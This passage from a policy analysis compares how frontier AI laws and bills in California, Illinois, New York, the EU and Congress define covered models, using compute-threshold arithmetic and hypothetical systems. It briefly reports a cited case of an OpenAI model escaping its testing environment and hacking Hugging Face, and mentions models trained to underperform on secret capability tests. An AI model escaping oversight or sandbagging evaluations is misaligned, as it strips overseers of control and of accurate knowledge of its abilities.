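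Counting one model at a time causes problems for the ensemble, the hundred narrow planners from one algorithm, and the hundred retrained copies of a prover. The European Commission interprets "model" broadly because distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends. When a developer merges several models' weights, the Commission counts the compute used for all of them, but it has no such rule for networks that only exchange messages.

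The Commission takes a wider view of high-risk AI under the AI Act. Its draft guidelines would treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the guidelines would also have split architectures assessed as a whole to prevent circumvention, and would extend this approach to interconnected agents. This is a workable way to deal with an ensemble, but it applies to high-risk uses and not to the duties on systemic risk.

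The assumption about training may become the most important of the four. The office agent's notes, the flaw finder's stored attacks and an expert's hand-written rules all add ability with little or no additional training compute. Even when the compute used for later learning counts toward the threshold, the total may not pass it until months after the system becomes dangerous.

### Why the definitions cover harmless systems

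The laws cover harmless systems mostly because of their compute thresholds, since a harmless system with general abilities can exceed 10^26 operations as easily as a dangerous one. The resulting duty to publish documents is a modest burden for a large company.

The burden will fall on more developers over time because the compute threshold is fixed and training runs keep growing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites unnamed analysts who project about 30 models above the American threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These figures match those in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025).

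Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training. It then assumed that other models would be spread below that maximum as they had been in past years, and counted how many would exceed each threshold. It ran the calculation for three scenarios.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
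| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest run today would be only about 1 percent of the largest run in three years:

1 ÷ 4.6³ ≈ 0.01

The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many citations, and it counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. The legal total could therefore be higher. At the 10^23 level, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models but considered only 156 of them notable.

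But Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26. If so, the count for the start of 2027 may be closer to the conservative scenario than to the median. The firm gives no source either, and developers rarely publish their compute, so the forecast is still hard to check.

A growing number of models above the threshold does not prove that over-inclusion is growing. A model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon does not become safer because two hundred newer models are more capable. Models above the threshold in 2030 would be wrongly covered only if they lacked dangerous abilities, and whether they lack them depends on how closely compute correlates with those abilities.

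### How well compute tracks danger

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations, which researchers call gains in algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

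That range makes a large difference to a fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous skill took exactly 10^26 operations to train when California enacted its law. Three years later, the same skill would take:

| Halving time | Gain per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |

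At every rate, the model would fall well below the American threshold. It would stay above the EU's 10^25 only at the slowest rate.

Later research suggests that a single rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments and a review of other studies could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models may therefore have improved much more slowly than the overall rate implies, which makes a dangerous ensemble of small models somewhat less likely in the near future.

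These figures show that a fixed amount of compute produces more ability over time. They all concern predicting text, though, so they are not direct evidence about hacking or weapons, let alone robots.

Compute can also be an unreliable measure of capability when comparing models from the same company. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI had apparently gained more by expanding reinforcement learning on a smaller model than by making the initial training run larger. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute.

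In a separate survey from about mid-2025, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, GPT-5 was below the American threshold. But Epoch inferred the figure from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5 could have been above or below the threshold.

The same Epoch survey identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Thirty generate text and the other three generate video. Epoch also searched audio generation, biology and game playing, and found no publicly disclosed model trained with that much compute. The European Commission chose the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations with the help of eight reference models, of which seven were language models and one was an image generator.

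#### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to find general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. Compute tends to rise with capability and is hard to reduce without losing performance. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can in principle verify it. But Heim and Koessler regard it only as a first filter, and they think regulators should examine the selected models by other means, such as capability tests, before deciding what precautions to require.

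Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, is much more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds in their current form to work. For example, the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B within about a year. By the rule of six, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23, a fifth as many. Better data, further training and extra computation at the time of use can all raise a model's ability without a larger initial training run.

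Heim and Koessler accept that compute is imprecise, so Hooker's examples don't refute them. If a compute filter selects some harmless models, the next step removes them. Hooker's criticism is more damaging when the filter misses a dangerous model, because the next step never examines it. AlphaGeometry's network and the robot that folded shirts both reached expert-level skill with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. Neither is dangerous, but they show that a threshold based on language models is a poor guide to how much compute other designs need.

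The argument for using a threshold as a first filter also fits the EU's law better than the American ones. The EU's law has a second step, because developers can rebut their model's classification and the EU can designate smaller models. The state statutes have no such step, so a developer above the threshold can't escape its duties by showing that its model is harmless, and no agency can extend those duties to a dangerous model below the threshold.

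### Hardware that the unit does not fit

Both laws measure training in arithmetic operations, which assumes a digital computer. An analog chip can store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. When voltages that represent the inputs pass through a grid of these devices, each resulting current equals the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 devices does in one step what would take a digital computer about two million operations, but it arguably performs no "integer or floating-point operations".

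A court could deal with analog chips fairly easily. The Illinois General Assembly, like the other two legislatures, sets the threshold as "a quantity of computing power", so operations can serve as a unit of measurement even for hardware that doesn't perform them. The EU text is less flexible because it mentions only floating-point operations. The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally whatever their precision, but doesn't explain how to count a calculation done with an electric current. The question is mostly hypothetical for now, because developers usually train a network on digital chips before transferring it to analog ones.

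Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells exchange brief signals. Intel's Loihi 2 is digital and uses integer arithmetic, so the state unit applies to it. But its artificial neurons compute little when they receive no signals, so a network on such a chip could have a much lower operation total than an equally capable conventional network.

A quantum computer is the hardest case. It applies operations called gates to quantum bits, or qubits. Gates are not integer or floating-point operations, so a count of those would be zero. A regulator could instead count the operations an ordinary computer would need to simulate the same process. Simulating 50 qubits means tracking 2^50, or about 10^15, numbers, and each gate takes roughly 10^16 operations. About ten billion gates would then reach the American threshold of 10^26, even if the program did nothing useful. Today's quantum computers can't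 run that many gates reliably, but neither count would be a sensible measure of what such a machine had learned.

### What a court could fix

A generous reading can settle what an unclear word means. It can't remove a condition or change a number.

| Error | Could a court cure it? |
|---|---|
| Self-play experience might not be a "data set" | yes |
| Actions and movements might not be general output | yes |
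| Self-play games, or search used for retraining, might not count as training | yes |
| Analog hardware might not perform the right "operations" | yes, more easily under the state definition |
| Separate networks work as one system | only on a strained reading of "model" |
| A narrow system is dangerous | no |
| Ability comes from notes, rules or tools and not from training | no, if the model is below the threshold |
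| The compute threshold is too high or too low | no |

The first three cures would help most with the planner and the robot world model. They are more likely in California, which requires its law to be construed liberally. But a developer has to know whether the law applies before it starts training, and a judge's broad reading may come years later. Some broad readings would also cover more systems that are harmless, such as the network that learns thousands of games.

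The American states need new legislation to fix the last three errors. The California Department of Technology can recommend changes but can't make them. In Illinois, the agency that receives incident reports must list any recommended updates to the law, but the General Assembly's engrossed text doesn't require the agency's first report until January 1, 2029. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, by then it will be about a thirteenth of what it was when the governor signed the act in July 2026.

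The EU has a quicker route because the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the AI Act already gives it. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. It can't change the definition of a general-purpose AI model this way, so covering a team of separately trained specialist models would probably still take an amendment to the Act.

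So far, the debate in Europe has mostly concerned over-inclusion. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

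A higher compute threshold would exclude more of the harmless models, but also more of the dangerous ones that need little compute. Better criteria for systemic risk could help cover those dangerous models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed reviewing the threshold as a priority and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to postpone.

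### Which systems the definitions handle best and worst

The definitions work best for robots, largely because engineers tend to build robot controllers from language models. Such a controller inherits broad training data and the ability to generate text, and it may inherit a large compute total. A court could settle the one serious dispute, which is whether movement is a general output. This success depends on current engineering practice and on the assumption that the fleet's model took 2 × 10^26 operations.

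In the EU, a robot not covered by the rules on general-purpose models would still have to meet product-safety requirements. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus moved the AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules and into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2, 2028 to write the equivalent requirements.

The planner and the learning agent fall in between. A court could bring the planner under the state definition, but only if it decided three questions in the regulator's favor. The EU's lifecycle rule suits the learning agent well, while the state definition would cover it late, if at all.

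The hybrid of neural and symbolic reasoning has the worst result in the table because neither law clearly covers its dangerous version. This is mostly due to the flaw finder's narrow purpose. A single neural network built only to attack computers would fall outside the state definition for the same reason.

The ensemble is the clearest case of an architecture that the definitions handle badly. If the company had used the same 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train one network with all the abilities of its forty specialists, both laws would cover that network, and the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk. But the company trained forty separate networks, so the ensemble probably falls outside both laws.

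## How other legal triggers handle the same five systems

Frontier AI laws could instead use compute alone, money, a test of ability, company size, or a regulator's judgment about one model as the trigger. Examples of each appear in bills, an executive order, academic proposals and the EU AI Act. Without the state definition's conditions on data and output, a law could easily cover the self-play planner and the robot that never learned language, but it might also cover harmless tools that those conditions correctly exclude.

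As before, we assume that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $3 an hour to rent and runs at half its peak speed, so 10^24 operations cost about $1.7 million. For laws that depend on revenue, we first assume that each developer sells access to its system online and earned over $500 million from it last year.

### Compute without generality

The simplest change is to delete the words about data and generality. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a system as "a particular model, program, or tool".

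Under this wording, nobody would need to decide whether the planner's experience is a data set or whether its actions are general output. The bill also defines computing power to include resources used to train, validate and run models. A regulator could therefore argue more easily that the planner's games and the search the flaw finder uses to retrain itself both count. Their developers could still point to the word "trained", but the regulator would probably win.

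The words "program, or tool" make the ensemble easier to classify, because forty networks joined by a coordinating program are clearly one program, even though they are hard to describe as one model. The bill also applies to anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system, so the bank whose copy of the office agent crossed the threshold would have duties.

But the bill would also cover the code completer and probably the theorem prover and the translation suite. A weather model trained with 10^27 operations, which neither current law covers, would need federal testing too. A translation company could have to submit forty translation models to tests of whether they deceive their operators. These mistakes would have more serious consequences than they do under the state laws. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request.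 They could not release a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

A supporter of the bill could reply that very few narrow systems use that much compute. All the models that Epoch AI found above 10^25 operations generate text or video, so most of the mistakes are hypothetical for now. Testing is also a sensible second step after a compute filter, but the bill has no provision for releasing a system from the program once tests show it is harmless.

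As of June 2026, the bill's latest action was its referral to committee in September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The idea may survive in another form, since one title of a longer draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn has section headings that closely match the bill's.

### Compute and cost

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill had no conditions on data or output, so the robot fleet's world model would clearly have qualified. The planner's status would have depended only on whether its games counted toward its training compute.

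At $3 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $170 million, so any system that met the compute condition would also meet the cost condition. The cost condition would start to exclude some systems if computing became about 40 percent cheaper.

The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The office agent took only 6 × 10^25 operations before release, so it was not a covered model at that point, and its later learning would not meet the bill's definition of fine-tuning. To cover the agent, a regulator would have to argue that the original run and two hundred daily updates were one training process. The state definition is clearer on this point because it adds later training to the total.

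SB 1047 handled later changes better once a model was covered. It extended many duties to modified copies, so a covered model that had accumulated notes and tools for a year would still have been subject to the law.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models could prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The flaw finder and the team of specialists make this a serious objection. A state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million requirement, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. Lowering the main threshold to 10^25 operations would have had almost no effect, because that much computing costs about $17 million, far below the requirement.

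### Cost and revenue

A law can also base its threshold on money instead of operations. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. Congress, would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. The bill would apply only if the company also offers the technology to others, such as through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Covered companies would have to be able to shut their systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident.

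"Developed" is broader than "trained" and more clearly includes the planner's games and the flaw finder's search. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software as well as models, so it covers the whole team of specialists. Using a price also avoids having to count operations on analog or quantum hardware, provided that someone rents out comparable machines.

The price is harder to determine because cloud companies charge very different amounts for the same chip. The Secretary would decide which price prevails.

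| Assumed price of an H100 hour | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| $3.00 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| $7.50 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

The office agent's original training would cost about $101 million at a rental price of $3 an hour and $84 million at $2.50. A small change in rental prices could therefore determine whether the version that learns only through notes is covered.

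A threshold set in dollars also becomes outdated as a measure of ability faster than one set in operations. Suppose computing becomes 30 percent cheaper each year and the compute needed for a given skill halves every eight months. After three years, computing would cost about a third as much, and the skill would need about a twenty-third of the operations. A skill that originally cost $100 million to train would then cost about $1.5 million.

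#### Companies without revenue

The revenue condition excludes companies with little revenue, such as Physical Intelligence, however capable their systems are. A company that launched a dangerous product in January 2027 could not meet the condition before January 2028, because the condition is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that used its flaw finder only in-house would never meet it.

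Supporters can reply that the ability to shut a system down matters most when many customers rely on it, and that new companies would struggle most with extra duties. This is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, but a flaw finder could be used to attack a hospital even if it had no customers, and its developer may have more reason than a large company to take risks.

The revenue test would cover OpenAI, which earns far more than $500 million a year and whose accident helped to prompt the bill. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites an OpenAI model that escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A lawyer could still dispute whether the emergency power would apply to a similar attack, because the bill's definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing. The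 bill was still in committee in October 2026, with 12 cosponsors, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

### A classified test of hacking ability

The most direct trigger is a test of what a model can do. President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of cyber ability. Developers can ask the government to test a model during development. If it qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly doesn't authorize a licensing requirement.

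This trigger suits the flaw finder better than any other trigger does because it doesn't depend on what data the system learned from, how general its output is or how much compute it used. The planner would qualify for the same reason, and all five harmless systems would correctly be excluded.

The trigger works less well for systems whose abilities change or come from several parts. The office agent can't break into a well-defended system at release, so it would not qualify then, but it could learn the skill 60 days later. The government would need to test it again, with the agent's notes and tools. The order also refers to models, and no member of the team of specialists would qualify by itself, so someone would have to submit the whole team. The test doesn't measure physical danger, so the robot fleets would qualify only if they could also hack.

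This comparison also favors the test of cyber ability, because four of the five dangerous examples involve hacking. The test would look much worse if the examples included a model that designed pathogens.

#### Whether the officials finished the test

The order set a deadline of August 1 for both the test and the voluntary framework. The framework appears to be finished, but the state of the classified test is unknown. On August 3, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to The Next Web, but didn't separately confirm that the test was ready. DiMolfetta (2026) reported later that month in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had a key role in the testing program, but its deputy director didn't identify the companies taking part.

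The White House still hadn't released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers a lawsuit over the secrecy. Protect Democracy, which brought the suit, had requested records and received 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

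#### Should the test be secret?

The government has a good reason to classify the test itself. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing the questions would also help a developer train a model to do badly on them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says that early knowledge of offensive abilities may be strategically valuable, and argues that the science of testing is too immature for the government to be hiding much.

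But Hickok also points out that smaller companies and independent researchers can't learn where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while open-source developers largely missed the preview. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would also exempt lower-cost "open" models. A team of low-cost open specialist models might therefore avoid the test, however well it could hack.

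The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

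The government could answer most of Hickok's objection by publishing a description of the ability that counts, such as breaking into a defended corporate network without human help, while keeping the test questions secret. For now the secrecy has limited legal consequences, because a developer can decline to take part without penalty. The secrecy would be much harder to defend if Congress made the test compulsory.

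### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI, using a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. The company's duties would concern how it manages risk across all its work.

Under this approach, a system's architecture makes no difference. The law would cover all five systems if Google built them and none if a small company did. The office agent's notes, the hundred narrow planners and the forty specialists would cause no dispute about where a model begins or ends. Covering Google's Go player would do little harm, because Google would already have a company-wide safety framework.

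A spending threshold is better than a revenue threshold at covering small companies with dangerous systems, because developers usually spend heavily before they sell anything. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, partly takes this approach. Its middle tier covers frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. But they must also have earned more than $50 million, and a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The tier would therefore cover Ineffable Intelligence only if the company had spent nearly all of the $1.1 billion it has raised and earned more than $50 million, and if experience counted as a data set.

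A law that relied only on spending would still need to define what spending counts. A carmaker could spend $1 billion on driver assistance, and a social network could spend as much on choosing advertisements. If legislators excluded these companies by counting only spending on "general" AI, they would again face the dispute over what "general" means.

Counting users would work much worse, because the number of users is a poor guide to whether a system could cause a catastrophe. A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year and including users of affiliated companies. A popular translation suite could reach that number, but a flaw finder or a fleet of 10,000 robots almost certainly wouldn't. The number of users may still be a sensible trigger for consumer protection.

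### Designating models one at a time

The EU combines a compute threshold with individual decisions. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the model's parameters, data, compute, autonomy, tools, results on capability tests and number of business users. The criteria also include the model's types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example, so they aren't limited to language.

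The Commission's power to designate models would help most with robots. If a dangerous fleet ran on a model trained with 10^24 operations, the presumption of systemic risk would not apply, but the Commission could still designate the model. Among the five systems compared here, designation could change only the result for the separately trained team, and only if its specialists count as a coordinator's tools. Every dangerous system that clearly includes a general-purpose model already exceeds 10^25 operations, and the Commission cannot designate anything that isn't a general-purpose model.

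Companies could object that they can't predict an individual decision from a list of broad criteria. The Commission must give reasons, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, which makes the power less arbitrary. A harder objection to answer is that the Commission may not know which models to examine. Providers below the threshold don't have to notify it or report serious incidents, so the Commission would depend on the panel, public tests and the press.

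### The systems side by side

The table leaves out EU designation and the company trigger, which gives the same result in every row. For SB 1047 and H.R. 9917, it uses the $3 price. It assumes that H.R. 9917's revenue and access conditions are met, and that the secret threshold in the June order is low enough to include a system that can break into well-defended networks. It shows the systems that keep learning as they are on day 201.

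| System | S. 2938: compute | SB 1047: compute and cost | H.R. 9917: cost and revenue | June order: hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | | | | |
| Go player | no | no | no | no |
| Warehouse arm | no | no | no | no |
| Theorem prover | probably | disputed | probably | no |
| Code completer | yes | disputed | yes | no |
| Translation suite | probably | probably not | yes | no |
| **Dangerous** | | | | |
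| General planner | probably | disputed | yes | yes |
| Robot fleet, built on a language model | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Robot fleet, world model without language | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Flaw finder | probably | disputed | probably | yes |
| Office agent, new weights | yes | disputed | yes | only if retested |
| Office agent, notes only | no | no | yes, narrowly | only if retested with its notes |
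| Team of specialists, shared base | probably | probably not | yes | only if tested together |
| Team of specialists, trained separately | probably | probably not | yes | only if tested together |

The revenue condition in H.R. 9917 matters more than any of its technical requirements, because every answer in the bill's column would be "no" if the developers were new companies with no revenue.

S. 2938 probably covers seven of the eight dangerous systems, while the state definition clearly covers only two, but it also covers three of the five harmless ones. That is a poor tradeoff if developers must hand over weights and training data, but a much better one if they only have to publish a safety framework. Legislators could therefore use a broad trigger for disclosure and require a capability test before imposing stricter duties. The long-term planning agent proposal would ban a class of systems,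 so it would need an even more precise trigger.

### Who can change each definition

Every trigger will need revision as training gets cheaper and designs change, but the power to revise varies a great deal.

| Law or bill | Who can change it | What they can change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | the Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | the whole definition | either |
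| New York's RAISE Act | the Legislature; a state office can make rules | the whole definition; rules can probably only clarify it | either |
| Illinois's act | the General Assembly, after yearly recommendations from a state agency | the whole definition | either |
| FRONTIER Act | a Commerce Department official | thresholds for compute, revenue and spending | up only |
| S. 2938 | the Secretary of Energy, with a joint resolution of Congress | the whole definition | either |
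| SB 1047 | a state agency, with the approval of a nine-member board | compute thresholds | either |
| H.R. 9917 | the Secretary of Homeland Security | the definitions of covered technology and covered entity | either |
| June order | the NSA director | the classified threshold | either |
| EU AI Act | the European Commission, by delegated act | the 10^25 threshold and the benchmarks | either |

New York's office could probably decide by rule that compute used for self-play games counts as training compute and that movement can be a general output. Companies would then know their status before training, without waiting for a court. The office probably could not lower the 10^26 threshold or remove the condition on generality, because a rule can normally interpret the words of a statute but not replace them.

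The Secretary of Energy's power under S. 2938 adds very little because it depends on a joint resolution, which has to pass both houses and go to the president, much as a new bill does.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the official must set thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Those improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official may only raise it. The bill requires a review at least every two years. If the compute needed for a dangerous skill halves every eight months, it would fall to an eighth in that time.

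One argument for allowing only increases is that it protects smaller companies from an official suddenly extending the law to them, and leaves the decision to widen it to Congress. But the bill would also stop states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so if Congress didn't act, the states could no longer fill the gap.

H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, with few limits on the result. The Secretary could quickly extend the law to a new robot company, but an administration could also change the definition to target a company it disliked. Affected companies could challenge the rule in court.

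In the EU, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to a delegated act, and they can extend that by another three. The Commission can also revise its guidelines without amending the Act. For example, it could add actions and movement to the indicative criterion about language and images.

An executive order of September 29, 2026, calls for a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" by November 28, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It is unclear whether any legal duty would depend on the term.

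### Can quick correction excuse a narrow definition?

A legislator could defend a narrow definition by promising to widen it when a dangerous system appears outside it. California's legislature comes close to this argument in its findings, where it acknowledges that smaller models may require later legislation. The argument is fair in principle because nobody can predict every design, and a narrow law burdens fewer companies in the meantime.

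A legislature can amend an AI law within months. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act about three months after she signed the original. If the compute needed for a given skill halves every eight months, it falls by only about 23 percent in three months. A small safety margin in the threshold could cover that delay.

But those three months count only from when Hochul signed the first version, and she had already negotiated the changes with legislators by then. The final text came about nine months after the Legislature passed the first version in June 2025, and the law doesn't apply until January 2027. The amendment also removed the clause on distilled models, so it is evidence of how quickly a state can narrow a definition. Widening one would probably meet more resistance from the companies it newly covered.

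California's normal schedule is slower. If the Department of Technology recommended a change by January 1, 2027, and the Legislature passed it that year, the new definition would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, about 27 months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute needed for a skill halved every eight months, the same rate as before, a skill that took 10^26 operations when he signed would take about 10^25 by then.

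Some risks develop faster than any legislature can act. The office agent learned to break into networks within 60 days, so even an amendment as fast as New York's, which took three months, would have passed too late. For that agent, the EU's existing duty to keep assessing risk is more useful than a power to change the definition later.

Correcting the gap quickly also depends on someone noticing it. The state laws require incident reports only from developers of frontier models, so California would learn about an accident with the flaw finder from victims or the press. The review would have very little information about the systems the law misses. A duty to report serious incidents involving any AI system would help, even if every other duty still applied only to frontier models.

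The argument for a narrow definition is therefore strongest when the error is in a number that a regulator can raise or lower, as the Commission can with the 10^25 threshold. It is weak for the state laws' treatment of ensembles and narrow systems, which only a legislature can fix. It is weakest for the FRONTIER Act, because its official could not lower the compute threshold even after seeing that it was too high.
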